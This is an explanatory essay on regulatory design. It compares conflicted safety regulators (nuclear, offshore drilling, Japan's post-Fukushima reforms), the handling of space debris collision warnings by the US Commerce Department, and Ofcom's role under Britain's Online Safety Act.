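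Internationally, the number of plans has grown much faster than the means to carry them out. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a new global action plan for 2026 to 2036, according to Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance*. WHO's 2026 survey found that 173 countries had national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22 percent of countries reported both the necessary funding and full implementation, according to KBC's *WHO warns of gaps in global flight against antimicrobial resistance*. Governments assess themselves, so the true share may be lower. Only 36 percent reported a national reference laboratory able to test the selected bacteria and fungi for resistance, and the global target is 80 percent by 2030.

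*AMR Awareness Week*, a November 2026 opinion article in Down To Earth, complained that none of the four international bodies had taken the lead and that no secretariat at UN headquarters held them to their targets. Such a secretariat could make failures easier to see, but national governments would still control the hospitals, farms and sewage works.

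## Regulators that also promoted offshore drilling and nuclear power

Unlike antimicrobial resistance, where many bodies share responsibility, offshore drilling and nuclear power each had one agency that held most of the safety powers and appeared to own the hazard. But that agency also had to promote the industry, which conflicted with its safety role.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra check on a deepwater well costs $10 million in delay and reduces the chance of a $40 billion accident by 1 in 2,000. The check avoids an average of $20 million in accident losses, twice its cost. But the agency's head hears about every delay from the company and its allies in the legislature, while only one check in 2,000, on average, prevents an accident. An official who must also speed up drilling has a lawful reason to skip the check.

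### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created a conflict of this kind in 1954, when it allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) now had to both encourage the new industry and protect the public from it. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are supposed to flood a reactor with water if its normal cooling fails. The hearings lasted more than a year, and some government experts testified that they doubted the AEC's safety criteria. Critics concluded that the AEC's wish to see reactors built had affected its judgement.

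The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members serve fixed terms, with no more than three from one party. Research, promotion and weapons went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Both critics and supporters of nuclear power backed the split, the supporters because the 1973 oil embargo had made them want an agency devoted to energy research.

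In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. It found that some of the AEC's promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's staff and rules. The commission thought the NRC focused too much on licensing plants and too little on overall safety.

### The Minerals Management Service

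The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency's main offshore tasks were to lease areas of the seabed to oil companies, collect the government's share of the revenue, and regulate safety and environmental protection.

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil flowed into the sea. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors. In January 2011 it also concluded that MMS's mix of responsibilities had confused its goals and made it more open to outside pressure. A 1978 law called for both "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources and protection of people and the environment, but MMS had little guidance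 on how to balance the two. Demand for lease revenue and quick permits pushed it towards development. Bob Graham, the Commission's co-chairman, said the conflict "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

MMS also lacked the means to inspect properly. The Center for Public Integrity (2018) reported that it had fewer than 60 inspectors for more than 3,000 offshore facilities and had never set up an environmental enforcement programme. Michael Bromwich, who took over the agency after the spill, acknowledged that new inspectors learned from experienced colleagues, without formal training or certification (Facing South, *Federal inspectors clueless about cementing, oil spill panel finds*, 2010). Over two decades, the budget for leasing and regulation had stagnated or fallen while deepwater production boomed. The Commission's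 other co-chairman, William Reilly, said that regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010).

The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo. MMS had approved one of them, BP's plan to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the seabed.

Money and expertise might have mattered less if the rules had made companies manage their own risks. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require a documented safety management system covering both operators and contractors. The industry objected, and MMS didn't adopt the requirement until September 2010, five months after the blowout. MMS also proposed that companies report more accident data, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost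 too much.

Besides faulting MMS, the Commission wrote that the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger oversight (reprinted on a law blog as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure*, 2011).

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of the Minerals Management Service in May 2010. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over inspections and enforcement.

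The Commission welcomed the plan but thought it left safety too exposed to pressure for production. It wanted an independent safety agency inside the Interior Department, established by its own statute, funded by industry fees, and led by a technically qualified director serving a term of five or six years. Congress never passed such a law, so the two bureaus existed under a secretary's order.

### Japan's nuclear regulators

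When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011, Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between NISA and other parts of the ministry. Japan had joined an international convention that required an effective separation between regulating nuclear power and promoting it. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work but had much weaker powers.

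The tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down after losing their cooling. In July 2012, an independent commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, and led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the accident "manmade". It found that the regulators and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not order it to. In the early 1990s, the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked power companies to help explain why the rules need not cover a long loss of power.

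Kurokawa's commission described regulatory capture as well as a conflicted mandate, since the companies used their greater knowledge to avoid new rules. But the ministry's safety agency, NISA, also took a direct part in promoting nuclear power. In 2011 Chubu Electric revealed that NISA had asked it to arrange for local people to ask favourable questions at a 2007 public meeting on nuclear fuel.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both bodies in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners for five-year terms with the Diet's consent. The NRA is attached to the Environment Ministry for administrative purposes, but ministers cannot direct its decisions. The law also barred staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, with some exceptions. The NRA can require existing reactors to meet new standards, a legal power NISA had largely lacked,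 and those that do not cannot run. By the end of 2024 Japan had restarted 14 reactors, compared with 54 in service before the accident.

In November 2024 the NRA rejected an application to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga, its first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards. Japanese rules forbid important reactor buildings above a fault that might move, and the plant's owner, Japan Atomic Power, could not rule out such a fault. The company had the burden of proof, so the NRA did not have to show that an earthquake was likely. Japan Atomic Power had also rewritten geological data, which made its application easier to refuse than one from a company with a clean record. Still, the decision kept a large reactor shut while the government wanted more nuclear power.

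The NRA has been less firm about keeping its powers. The reforms of 2012 limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. In February 2023 its commissioners voted four to one to accept a government plan to remove that limit from the law they administered. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new scientific knowledge nor a need for greater safety had prompted the change. Since June 2025 the industry minister has decided how long a reactor may operate, and can exclude from that total the years when it was shut for regulatory or certain other reasons. The NRA must still approve a reactor's safety at least every ten years from its thirtieth year, so it can stop a reactor that the minister has allowed to continue.

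### Carrigan's objection and the record of the separate bureau

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan challenges the view that combining tasks caused such failures. Using statistics, a formal model and a history of MMS, he argues that keeping competing tasks in one agency can sometimes be better than separating them. MMS had already put revenue collection and offshore regulation in different divisions. In 2008 an inspector general exposed the agency's worst scandal, which involved gifts, drugs and sex with industry employees. It centred on a revenue programme near Denver, far from the inspectors in the Gulf.

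Carrigan gives more weight to politics, arguing that MMS responded to voters and their representatives, who had come to favour production. In a chapter on the reforms in *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan asks whether the American response to the spill was effective change or symbolic action, which can leave people believing that the government has solved the underlying problem.

The defeat of MMS's data proposal supports Carrigan's explanation, because the opposition came from outside the agency. A separate safety bureau would have needed approval from the same White House office. Separation also makes some work harder, since the choice of where to lease affects how dangerous drilling will be, and a company may need both bureaus' agreement for one project. But structure still matters, because an agency head responsible only for safety has less reason to give way to political pressure, and any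 dispute with the leasing agency has to go to a higher official.

GAO's reviews of BSEE show that separation achieved little by itself. In February 2016 GAO reported that the bureau's restructuring had made limited progress in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement, and that it still used some pre-spill procedures. Another GAO review that year found that the Interior Department had worked hard to hire, train and keep inspectors but had not evaluated whether these efforts were effective, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report calls on DOI to evaluate post-Macondo staff upgrade steps* (2016). In 2022 GAO said that BSEE had done little about cyberattacks on offshore platforms. In 2024 it found that companies had missed the deadlines for more than 75 percent of the old wells and platforms due for removal in the Gulf, and that BSEE did not enforce those deadlines effectively.

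BSEE sold no leases and collected no royalties, so an internal conflict with those tasks cannot explain its failures. Weak management and too little expertise seem more likely causes. But MMS, which combined those tasks with regulation, had many of the same weaknesses, so the reviews don't show that a combined agency would have done better.

Europe offers some evidence for separating safety regulation from promotion. In the Houston Journal of International Law, Weaver cites the National Commission's finding that between 2004 and 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European waters. The Commission thought different systems of regulation were the most likely reason. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved offshore safety from its energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, a specialist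 regulator. But Britain also began requiring each operator to make a detailed case that its installation was safe, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of moving the regulator.

### The offshore merger of 2026

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum reversed much of the American split in July 2026. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, combines BOEM and BSEE into a single bureau under one director. Revenue collection stays separate, and existing safety regulations remain in force.

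The department argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff while sharing offices and much of their work. The National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore developers, blamed the division for inconsistencies and delays, according to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). These are real drawbacks of the kind Carrigan describes. Environmental groups replied that the government had split the old agency because nobody could trust its integrity. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported that senior Democrats asked for an investigation of the merger. Former investigators of offshore regulation warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight, according to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).

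The order's account of Deepwater Horizon is incomplete. It states that reviews found the root causes to be mainly operational failures by companies, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The National Commission blamed the companies for the immediate causes, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure. Keeping revenue collection separate does not address that criticism, because the Commission saw the main tension as between offshore development and safety.

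BOEM and BSEE had both reported to the same assistant secretary, so they were never fully independent of each other's aims. Under the merger, the new director can decide disagreements between leasing and safety staff, but must also advance the administration's energy priorities. The workload will grow because a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf over the coming decades, according to Schuler (2026) in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. Burgum gave the director nine months to settle the new structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. A safety division with its own budget and a protected head could preserve some of the separation, but the order does not require one.

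### Pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A secretary cannot merge the NRC with the Department of Energy by order, because Congress separated them by statute. But the NRC has lost some independence since 2025. That February, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

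In May 2025 another order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor, and weigh the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power alongside safety. Congress had moved in a similar direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required a new mission statement committing the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. Supporters of these changes argue that slow licensing also does harm if it prolongs the use of fossil fuels. NuScale, for example, applied for certification of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and did not get it until January 2023. A deadline can make a regulator more efficient without asking it to promote the industry, but requiring it to weigh the benefits of expansion brings back part of the choice the AEC faced.

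A further order in May 2025 let the Department of Energy, instead of the NRC, authorise some private test reactors, including at sites outside its national laboratories. The goal was to have at least three running by 4 July 2026. The department has long approved the safety of its own reactors and has the experts to do this, but for these private projects it both promotes the technology and decides whether the reactors are safe to run. The NRC must also create a faster route for commercial versions of designs the department has tested, and focus its review on risks the earlier tests did not cover.

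## Space debris and the move from the Pentagon to Commerce

In June 2018 President Trump chose the Department of Commerce to take over the military's job of warning civilian satellite operators about possible collisions. More than eight years later, Commerce still ran its warning service as a pilot program, and the military still held the most accurate tracking data.

### How debris breeds debris

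Objects in orbit can collide at 27,000 to 53,000 kilometres an hour, according to the National Academy of Public Administration's *Space Traffic Management* (2020), so a fragment the size of a marble can disable a satellite. In *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* (1978), the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais predicted that each collision would produce fragments that could cause further collisions. Their model suggested that a belt of debris could begin to form before 2000 and become a serious problem in the next century.

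The number of possible collisions grows faster than the number of objects, because each new object can hit any of the others. Drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings objects down within a few years from an altitude of 500 kilometres, but can take a century or more from 800.

Imagine a band of orbit with 1,000 objects, where one collision happens every 50 years and leaves 1,000 dangerous fragments. Collisions then add an average of 20 objects a year. If drag removes 3 percent of the objects each year, it takes away 30, and the band slowly clears. With 2,000 objects there are four times as many pairs, so collisions happen every 12.5 years and add 80 objects a year, while drag removes only 60. The band now fills up even if nobody launches anything. (The figures are invented, but real orbits have a similar tipping point.)

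On 10 February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, nearly 800 kilometres above Siberia. The crash produced about 2,000 fragments large enough to track. The American military was tracking both satellites, but it routinely checked only a small share of working satellites for close approaches. Iridium received no warning. The military then extended its checks to commercial satellites.

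The number of working satellites grew from about 2,800 in 2020 to more than 14,000 by early 2026, according to Tsyrulneva (2026) in *Space situational awareness in Southeast Asia*. She also cites a European Space Agency estimate of 40,000 tracked pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres. In November 2025 debris apparently cracked a window of China's Shenzhou-20 crew capsule, which led to the country's first emergency return mission.

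### How a collision warning works

Military radars and telescopes measure where an object is, and software fits an orbit to the measurements. The orbit is always somewhat uncertain, and the uncertainty grows as the software projects it days ahead. A computer compares the projected paths and picks out pairs of objects that are predicted to pass close to each other. The satellite operator then receives a message with the time of closest approach, the predicted distance and the uncertainty.

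Analysts turn these numbers into a probability. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction and much larger than the satellites, a good approximation is:

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here R is the distance between the two objects' centres when they touch, d is the predicted miss distance, and σ is the uncertainty in their relative position. With R at 10 metres and both d and σ at 500 metres, the probability is about 1 in 8,000. Many operators consider moving a satellite when the probability reaches about 1 in 10,000, so this would count as a serious warning.

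If better tracking cut σ to 100 metres and the predicted miss distance stayed the same, the probability would drop to about 1 in 50 million, and the alarm could be cancelled. But very poor tracking also produces a low probability. With σ at 5 kilometres, it is about 1 in 500,000, only because the objects' positions are so uncertain. An operator who looks only at the probability may conclude that a collision is unlikely when the tracking is too poor to tell.

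The threshold is a convention, and it allows some collisions. If operators ignored 10,000 warnings that each fell just below it, they should expect about one collision. SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites at much lower collision probabilities, which helps explain why they made nearly 50,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024.

A satellite's operator decides whether to move it. A manoeuvre uses fuel and can interrupt service, while a collision would spread debris among everyone else's satellites, so the operator has less reason to move than is best for all users of the orbit. There is no general right-of-way rule. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite after the estimated chance of hitting a Starlink satellite rose above 1 in 1,000. A fault in SpaceX's paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later warnings.

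### Who holds which part

The American military tracks objects in orbit and maintains the main catalogue of them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private satellites because they use radio frequencies. It has had rules on debris since 2004, and in 2022 it required new satellites in low orbits to come down within five years of finishing their work. In 2023 it fined the television company Dish $150,000 for leaving an old satellite in the wrong disposal orbit.

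The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches and re-entries, but its mandate does not cover what happens in orbit. NASA studies debris, leads work on the government's guidelines for limiting it, and protects its own spacecraft. None of these agencies has clear authority to order a private operator to move a working satellite out of another's way.

### What the directive transferred

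Commerce's main tasks under Trump's order, Space Policy Directive-3, were to run the public part of the military's catalogue, in a database open to data from other sources, and to be the focal point for collision warnings. The stated reason was that the military needed to concentrate on defending American interests in space.

The directive, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, is worded cautiously. It says Commerce "should be" the responsible civil agency, and it applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Pentagon kept the authoritative catalogue and control over the release of sensitive data. Three departments had to write space traffic standards together, in coordination with the State Department, NASA and the Director of National Intelligence. The directive also left every agency's existing legal authority unchanged, so Commerce gained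 no new power over operators.

Congress was unsure about the choice of Commerce. Many people thought NASA, the FAA or even the Pentagon would be more suitable, according to Government Executive's *Managing Space Traffic in an Increasingly Congested Orbit* (2020). Congress therefore paid for a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, a non-partisan body it had chartered to advise on public management.

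The study team interviewed more than 100 people and compared four candidates. The Pentagon and NASA did not want to provide the service for commercial operators. The FAA's space office had useful regulatory experience but was already straining to handle a surge in launches. Commerce's Office of Space Commerce ranked first, partly because it saw the task mainly as managing data and wanted to work through a network of companies and agencies.

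The study panel left funding and legal powers out of the scoring because Congress could supply both to any candidate. That was a fair way to compare agencies, but a winning score did not mean the agency would get either. The panel urged Congress to provide the money without delay, along with authority to regulate activities in orbit that existing licences did not cover.

The office's older duties also complicate the choice. By law, it promotes the American space industry, advocates for it within the government and seeks to remove legal obstacles to its growth. The old offshore drilling agency had a similar conflict in its mandate, though the office's conflict is weaker while it only sends warnings, which operators want. The conflict would matter more if the office had to impose costly rules on the same companies.

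### Eight years of uncertain money

The Office of Space Commerce usually received $1.8 million a year before the study, according to the National Space Society's *NAPA Endorses Office of Space Commerce to Head Space Traffic Management*. The National Academy of Public Administration published Commerce's estimates that the new work would cost $153 million to $219 million over the five years to 2024. The largest item was tracking data from private companies. The estimate for 2022 was at least $39.7 million, but Congress provided $16 million for the office that year and $70 million the next.

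In September 2024, more than six years after the directive, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) began sending warnings to a first group of operators. Via Satellite (2025) reported that by May 2025 an operator could submit a satellite's planned path at any time and get an analysis within two to five minutes. Commerce planned a full release for early 2026.

Trump's second administration then tried to end TraCSS, which his first had started. It requested $10 million for the office and nothing for TraCSS in its 2026 budget proposal, according to SpaceNews' *Commerce Department budget proposal revives concerns about TraCSS*. The administration argued in budget documents that private companies could provide the service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program* noted that TraCSS was nearly ready at the time. Space, satellite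 and defence companies objected, and Congress provided $52.5 million for the office.

The administration requested $11 million for the office for 2027. The request did not mention TraCSS, but the office's director, Taylor Jordan, told a House subcommittee that the money would allow work on the system to continue, according to FedScoop's *Space commerce official says TraCSS work continues despite budget uncertainty*. He was also considering whether a contractor should own TraCSS and whether users should pay. Jewett (2026) reported in *TraCSS Traffic Coordination System Remains in Pilot Mode Due to Budget 'Uncertainty'* that the system was still a pilot in August because of budget "uncertainty".

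User fees became possible in December 2025, when Trump removed the directive's requirement that basic services be "free of direct user fees", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Fees could protect TraCSS from the annual fight over its budget. But they could also drive away universities and small companies, and collision warnings become less accurate for everyone when operators stop sharing their planned movements.

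Despite all this, operators kept joining. TraCSS had 17 pilot organisations in February 2026 and 90 in November, with more than 15,580 satellites between them, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026). The satellite count is weaker evidence of broad support than it seems, because SpaceX is a pilot user and has about 11,000 satellites in orbit. The office provides the service "as is", without any guarantee of accuracy or continuous access, and the government is immune from lawsuits over it.

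### Disputes over authority and data

While Commerce struggled to pay for warnings, the FCC proposed space safety rules that would require operators to share tracking data. Much of the industry supported the rules. In February 2026 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee, Brian Babin and Zoe Lofgren, told the commission that Congress had not clearly authorised it to regulate space safety or traffic. They asked it to postpone a vote scheduled for 22 July, according to Wattles's *Collisions in space are a growing concern* (2026).

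Their legal objection has some force, since the FCC's authority over satellites comes from its control of radio frequencies. But Commerce had no comparable power. In August 2026 it began a pilot scheme to certify new kinds of space missions, such as those outside existing licensing rules. Certification is voluntary and non-binding, and the FCC and FAA can decide whether to consider it, according to the National Law Review's *Office of Space Commerce Launches Mission Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Blocking the FCC would therefore protect Commerce's claim to the field, but it would not give operators a regulator.

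The most accurate data also stayed with the military. In autumn 2026 the Space Force gave SpaceX access to part of its high-accuracy catalogue in exchange for observations from Stargaze, SpaceX's own tracking system. Cole Donovan, who used to work on TraCSS, said this could give SpaceX an advantage over competing providers, according to UA.News' *US military granted SpaceX access to sensitive data*, which cited The Guardian. The Space Force said it exchanges data with several companies. The agreement's scope and its effect on other tracking services remained unclear, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Data Deal Links Stargaze to U.S. Space Tracking Catalog* (2026). Still, the agreement shows that the largest satellite operator could arrange data sharing with the military without going through the agency Trump had named as the focal point.

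Commerce's duty rests mainly on a presidential directive, and the White House has twice tried to cut the funding for it. The department depends on the Pentagon for much of its data and cannot make operators act on its warnings. If a collision followed a missed or ignored warning, Commerce, the military and the operator could blame one another.

### Leaving it to the military or to industry

The best argument for leaving warnings with the military is that it must track objects for defence anyway. It already has the sensors and trained staff, and a transfer adds a second computer system and another step for the data to pass through. The military also kept its own warning service running during Commerce's delays, so operators would still have received some warnings if TraCSS had been cancelled.

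The Pentagon did not want the civilian task, and the National Academy of Public Administration described serious limits to the military's system. Engineers had designed the network to detect missile attacks. Its software struggled with growing traffic, and staff spent much of their time checking results by hand. To protect secrets, the military told operators little about how it produced its warnings, so some operators distrusted them. When warnings were inaccurate, operators had to pay for extra analysis, make an expensive manoeuvre or ignore the danger. New software could fix some of these faults, but a military service would still have to put defence first.

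Private companies now run their own radars and telescopes, and SpaceX offers Stargaze warnings for free, according to SpaceNexus' blog article *TraCSS User Fees*. Competition could produce better forecasts than a government contract. The law also requires the Office of Space Commerce to ensure that the government does not compete with American companies over space services. TraCSS partly addresses this concern by buying data from those companies.

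The companies opposed the 2026 cuts, which is evidence against leaving the whole job to the market, though operators naturally prefer a service that taxpayers fund. A private provider can change its prices or stop offering warnings. If the main provider runs most of the satellites, its rivals have to trust it with their plans. Two private services may also give different collision probabilities for the same close approach, and neither would have a duty to resolve the difference.

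### An owner in a shared orbit

Even a well-funded American agency would control only part of the hazard. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country keeps jurisdiction over the objects it registers, including dead satellites and spent rocket stages. The United States cannot remove a Russian rocket stage without Russia's consent. It also could not stop China from destroying one of its own satellites in a 2007 weapons test, which created more than 3,000 trackable fragments.

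Commerce has tried to share information more widely. By November 2026, 13 foreign governments had TraCSS accounts, including Britain, Germany and South Korea, but not China or Russia. These accounts are read-only, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Goes Global*. The European Union runs its own tracking network, and the two services have studied how to exchange data.

Sharing also depends on operators who have no obligation to Commerce. In December 2025 SpaceX said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from one of its Starlink satellites, and that nobody had coordinated the new satellite's path with other operators. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that it chooses launch windows to avoid known satellites and debris. American officials could warn the Chinese operator but could not make it disclose its plans.

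## Online harms and the choice of Ofcom

Britain's Parliament made Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, responsible for safety on social media and let it fine companies up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue. That is more power than the US Department of Commerce has over satellite operators, which it can warn but not command.

### Why platforms had no regulator

During the 2010s several British bodies each dealt with part of the harm on social media, but none could make a company run a safer service. Under an EU directive of 2000, which Britain wrote into its own law two years later, a company that hosted other people's posts was not liable for illegal material unless it knew about the material and failed to remove it quickly. The directive also barred governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users posted. These rules protected small websites from lawsuits over posts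 their staff had never read, but they also gave large companies little legal reason to look for illegal posts.

The police could investigate a threat or an abusive image, one offender at a time, but they had no authority over the software that companies used to select what children saw. Many of the posts that worried parents, such as those glorifying extreme dieting, broke no law.

Ofcom set standards for television and on-demand programmes. The Information Commissioner's Office enforced data protection law, which governed how a company used a child's personal data but not most of what the child saw. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that internet companies fund, had helped them find and remove child sexual abuse images since 1996. For most other harms, each company wrote its own rules and decided how strictly to enforce them.

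The Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to check users' ages, and ministers chose the British Board of Film Classification, which rates films, to regulate them. The government delayed the start several times and abandoned the plan in October 2019. The checks would not have applied to social media, where children could also find pornography.

### The duty of care

William Perrin, a former senior civil servant, and Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, proposed a different approach. They began to set it out in a series of articles for the Carnegie UK Trust, a charitable foundation (Perrin and Woods, 2018, *Harm Reduction In Social Media*). Their model was health and safety law, which makes employers responsible for reducing risks rather than listing every way a machine might injure a worker. *Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019) proposed that social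 media companies have a similar duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to their users.

The duty would apply to a company's systems more than to individual posts. Suppose a teenager looks up a diet and the site's software then recommends posts about ever more extreme diets. Deleting one of those posts changes little, because the software will recommend another. Under a duty of care, the company would have to assess the risk from its recommendations and reduce it.

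Carnegie UK Trust's *Internet Harm Reduction* added that the regulator should act on emerging evidence, since a service might have disappeared by the time scientists were certain about its effects. Under its proposal, individuals could not sue a company for breaching the duty, although Perrin and Woods had earlier said in the *Law Gazette* that people would have that right. Leaving enforcement to a regulator makes it clearer who is responsible, but an injured user depends on the regulator's priorities.

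The Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill* would have made Ofcom the regulator of online harms, to avoid "creating everything from scratch". Perrin had played a leading part in Ofcom's creation, so he knew what it could do but was not neutral about it.

### Molly Russell and the White Paper

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of material about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Her father, Ian, began to speak publicly about this in January 2019. By then the government had already promised a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans for a law, but the case gave the public a concrete example of harm that no regulator had a duty to prevent.

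The UK government's *Online Harms White Paper*, published on 8 April 2019, adopted the duty of care. Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible, said that "the era of self-regulation for online companies is over", according to LINX's *Online harms White Paper*.

The inquest into Molly's death took place in September 2022, while the bill was stalled in Parliament. A Pinterest executive admitted that the site had not been safe when she used it, but Meta's representative defended some of the Instagram posts she had seen. The coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He could demand evidence about one death but could not order the companies to change their services. He recommended that the government consider an independent regulator.

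In November 2022, ministers dropped the Online Safety Bill's duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics said the duties would restrict free speech. The bill kept its duties to protect children and became law as the Online Safety Act on 26 October 2023.

### Why the government chose Ofcom

The White Paper had left open whether to create a new regulator or use an existing one. In February 2020 the UK government said it was inclined to appoint Ofcom, and its *Online Harms White Paper* response (2020) confirmed the choice that December. Replies to the consultation were "balanced" on the question, according to Bird & Bird's *Online harms series*. The government argued mainly that using an existing regulator would help it introduce the new rules in good time.

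Ofcom also had experience of weighing harm against free expression in broadcasting. From November 2020 it supervised video-sharing services based in Britain, including TikTok and Snapchat, under rules that came from the EU. This gave its staff some practice with online companies before they took on the larger task of regulating online harms.

The new work was still very different from broadcasting. A television channel chooses its programmes and needs a licence, while a social media company carries millions of posts that its staff have not seen. Ofcom estimated that the Act would cover more than 100,000 services, many of them small or foreign.

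Choosing Ofcom saved less time than the government had hoped. The first main duties took effect in March 2025, five years after ministers named their preferred regulator. Ministers took about two years to introduce a bill, Parliament took another 19 months to pass it, and Ofcom then needed to consult on detailed codes. But Ofcom probably started earlier than a new body would have. It could hire staff and do research while Parliament debated, so it published its first draft codes within two weeks of the Act.

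### How the Act works

The Act covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users can see each other's posts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out the main duties. A service that carries users' posts must first assess how people might use it to commit crimes or come across illegal content. It must then take proportionate steps to prevent the most serious kinds, such as child sexual abuse images, and quickly remove any that appear. These duties began in March 2025.

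If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risks to them and protect them from material that is legal for adults. Since July 2025, services that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age checks, such as matching a user's face to photo identification, instead of relying on users to tick a box saying they are 18.

Ofcom's codes of practice turn these broad duties into specific measures. A company that follows the relevant code has legally met its duty. It can use other methods, but must then show that they work. In September 2026, for example, Ofcom added a measure recommending that higher-risk services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. Hash matching software converts a known illegal image into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads against it.

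Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £10 billion of revenue could be fined up to £1 billion. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a site.

Ofcom recovers its costs through fees on regulated companies, and it published its first list of companies liable to pay in October 2026. For the services the Act covers, it therefore has a clear duty, strong powers and its own funding, and it is accountable to Parliament. However, it cannot resolve individual complaints and uses them only as evidence about a service (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for members of Parliament).

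### From a concern to a remedy

A case against the file-sharing service Transfer.it ended without a fine, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a record of events by the law firm Reed Smith. In April 2026 Ofcom told the owner, Mega, that it was concerned about how Transfer.it assessed and limited the risk of child sexual abuse images. It gave Mega time to comply instead of opening a formal investigation. Mega revised its risk assessment and installed hash matching that also recognises altered copies. On 4 September Ofcom announced that it would take no further action for the time being. No one has published figures on how many images the new system stopped.

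The same day, Ofcom (2026) fined the provider of the pornography site Xgroovy £700,000 for lacking age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a legal demand for information. In a formal case, Ofcom gathers evidence, issues a provisional decision and lets the company respond before deciding on a penalty. Xgroovy introduced age checks and later blocked visitors from Britain.

Ofcom can find it harder to enforce its rules against foreign companies. The American forum 4chan sued Ofcom in a US court in August 2025 and refused to pay a £20,000 fine that Ofcom imposed in October. Ofcom can ask a British court to have such a site blocked, but users can often get around a block with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

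### Results so far

By January 2026 Ofcom had investigated 94 sites and apps. It had issued six fines, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026). It had also reviewed 104 risk assessments during 2025 and told 11 platforms it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revised versions or more information. Snapchat's first revision still understated the likelihood of illegal content, and the company rewrote its assessment only after Ofcom threatened enforcement.

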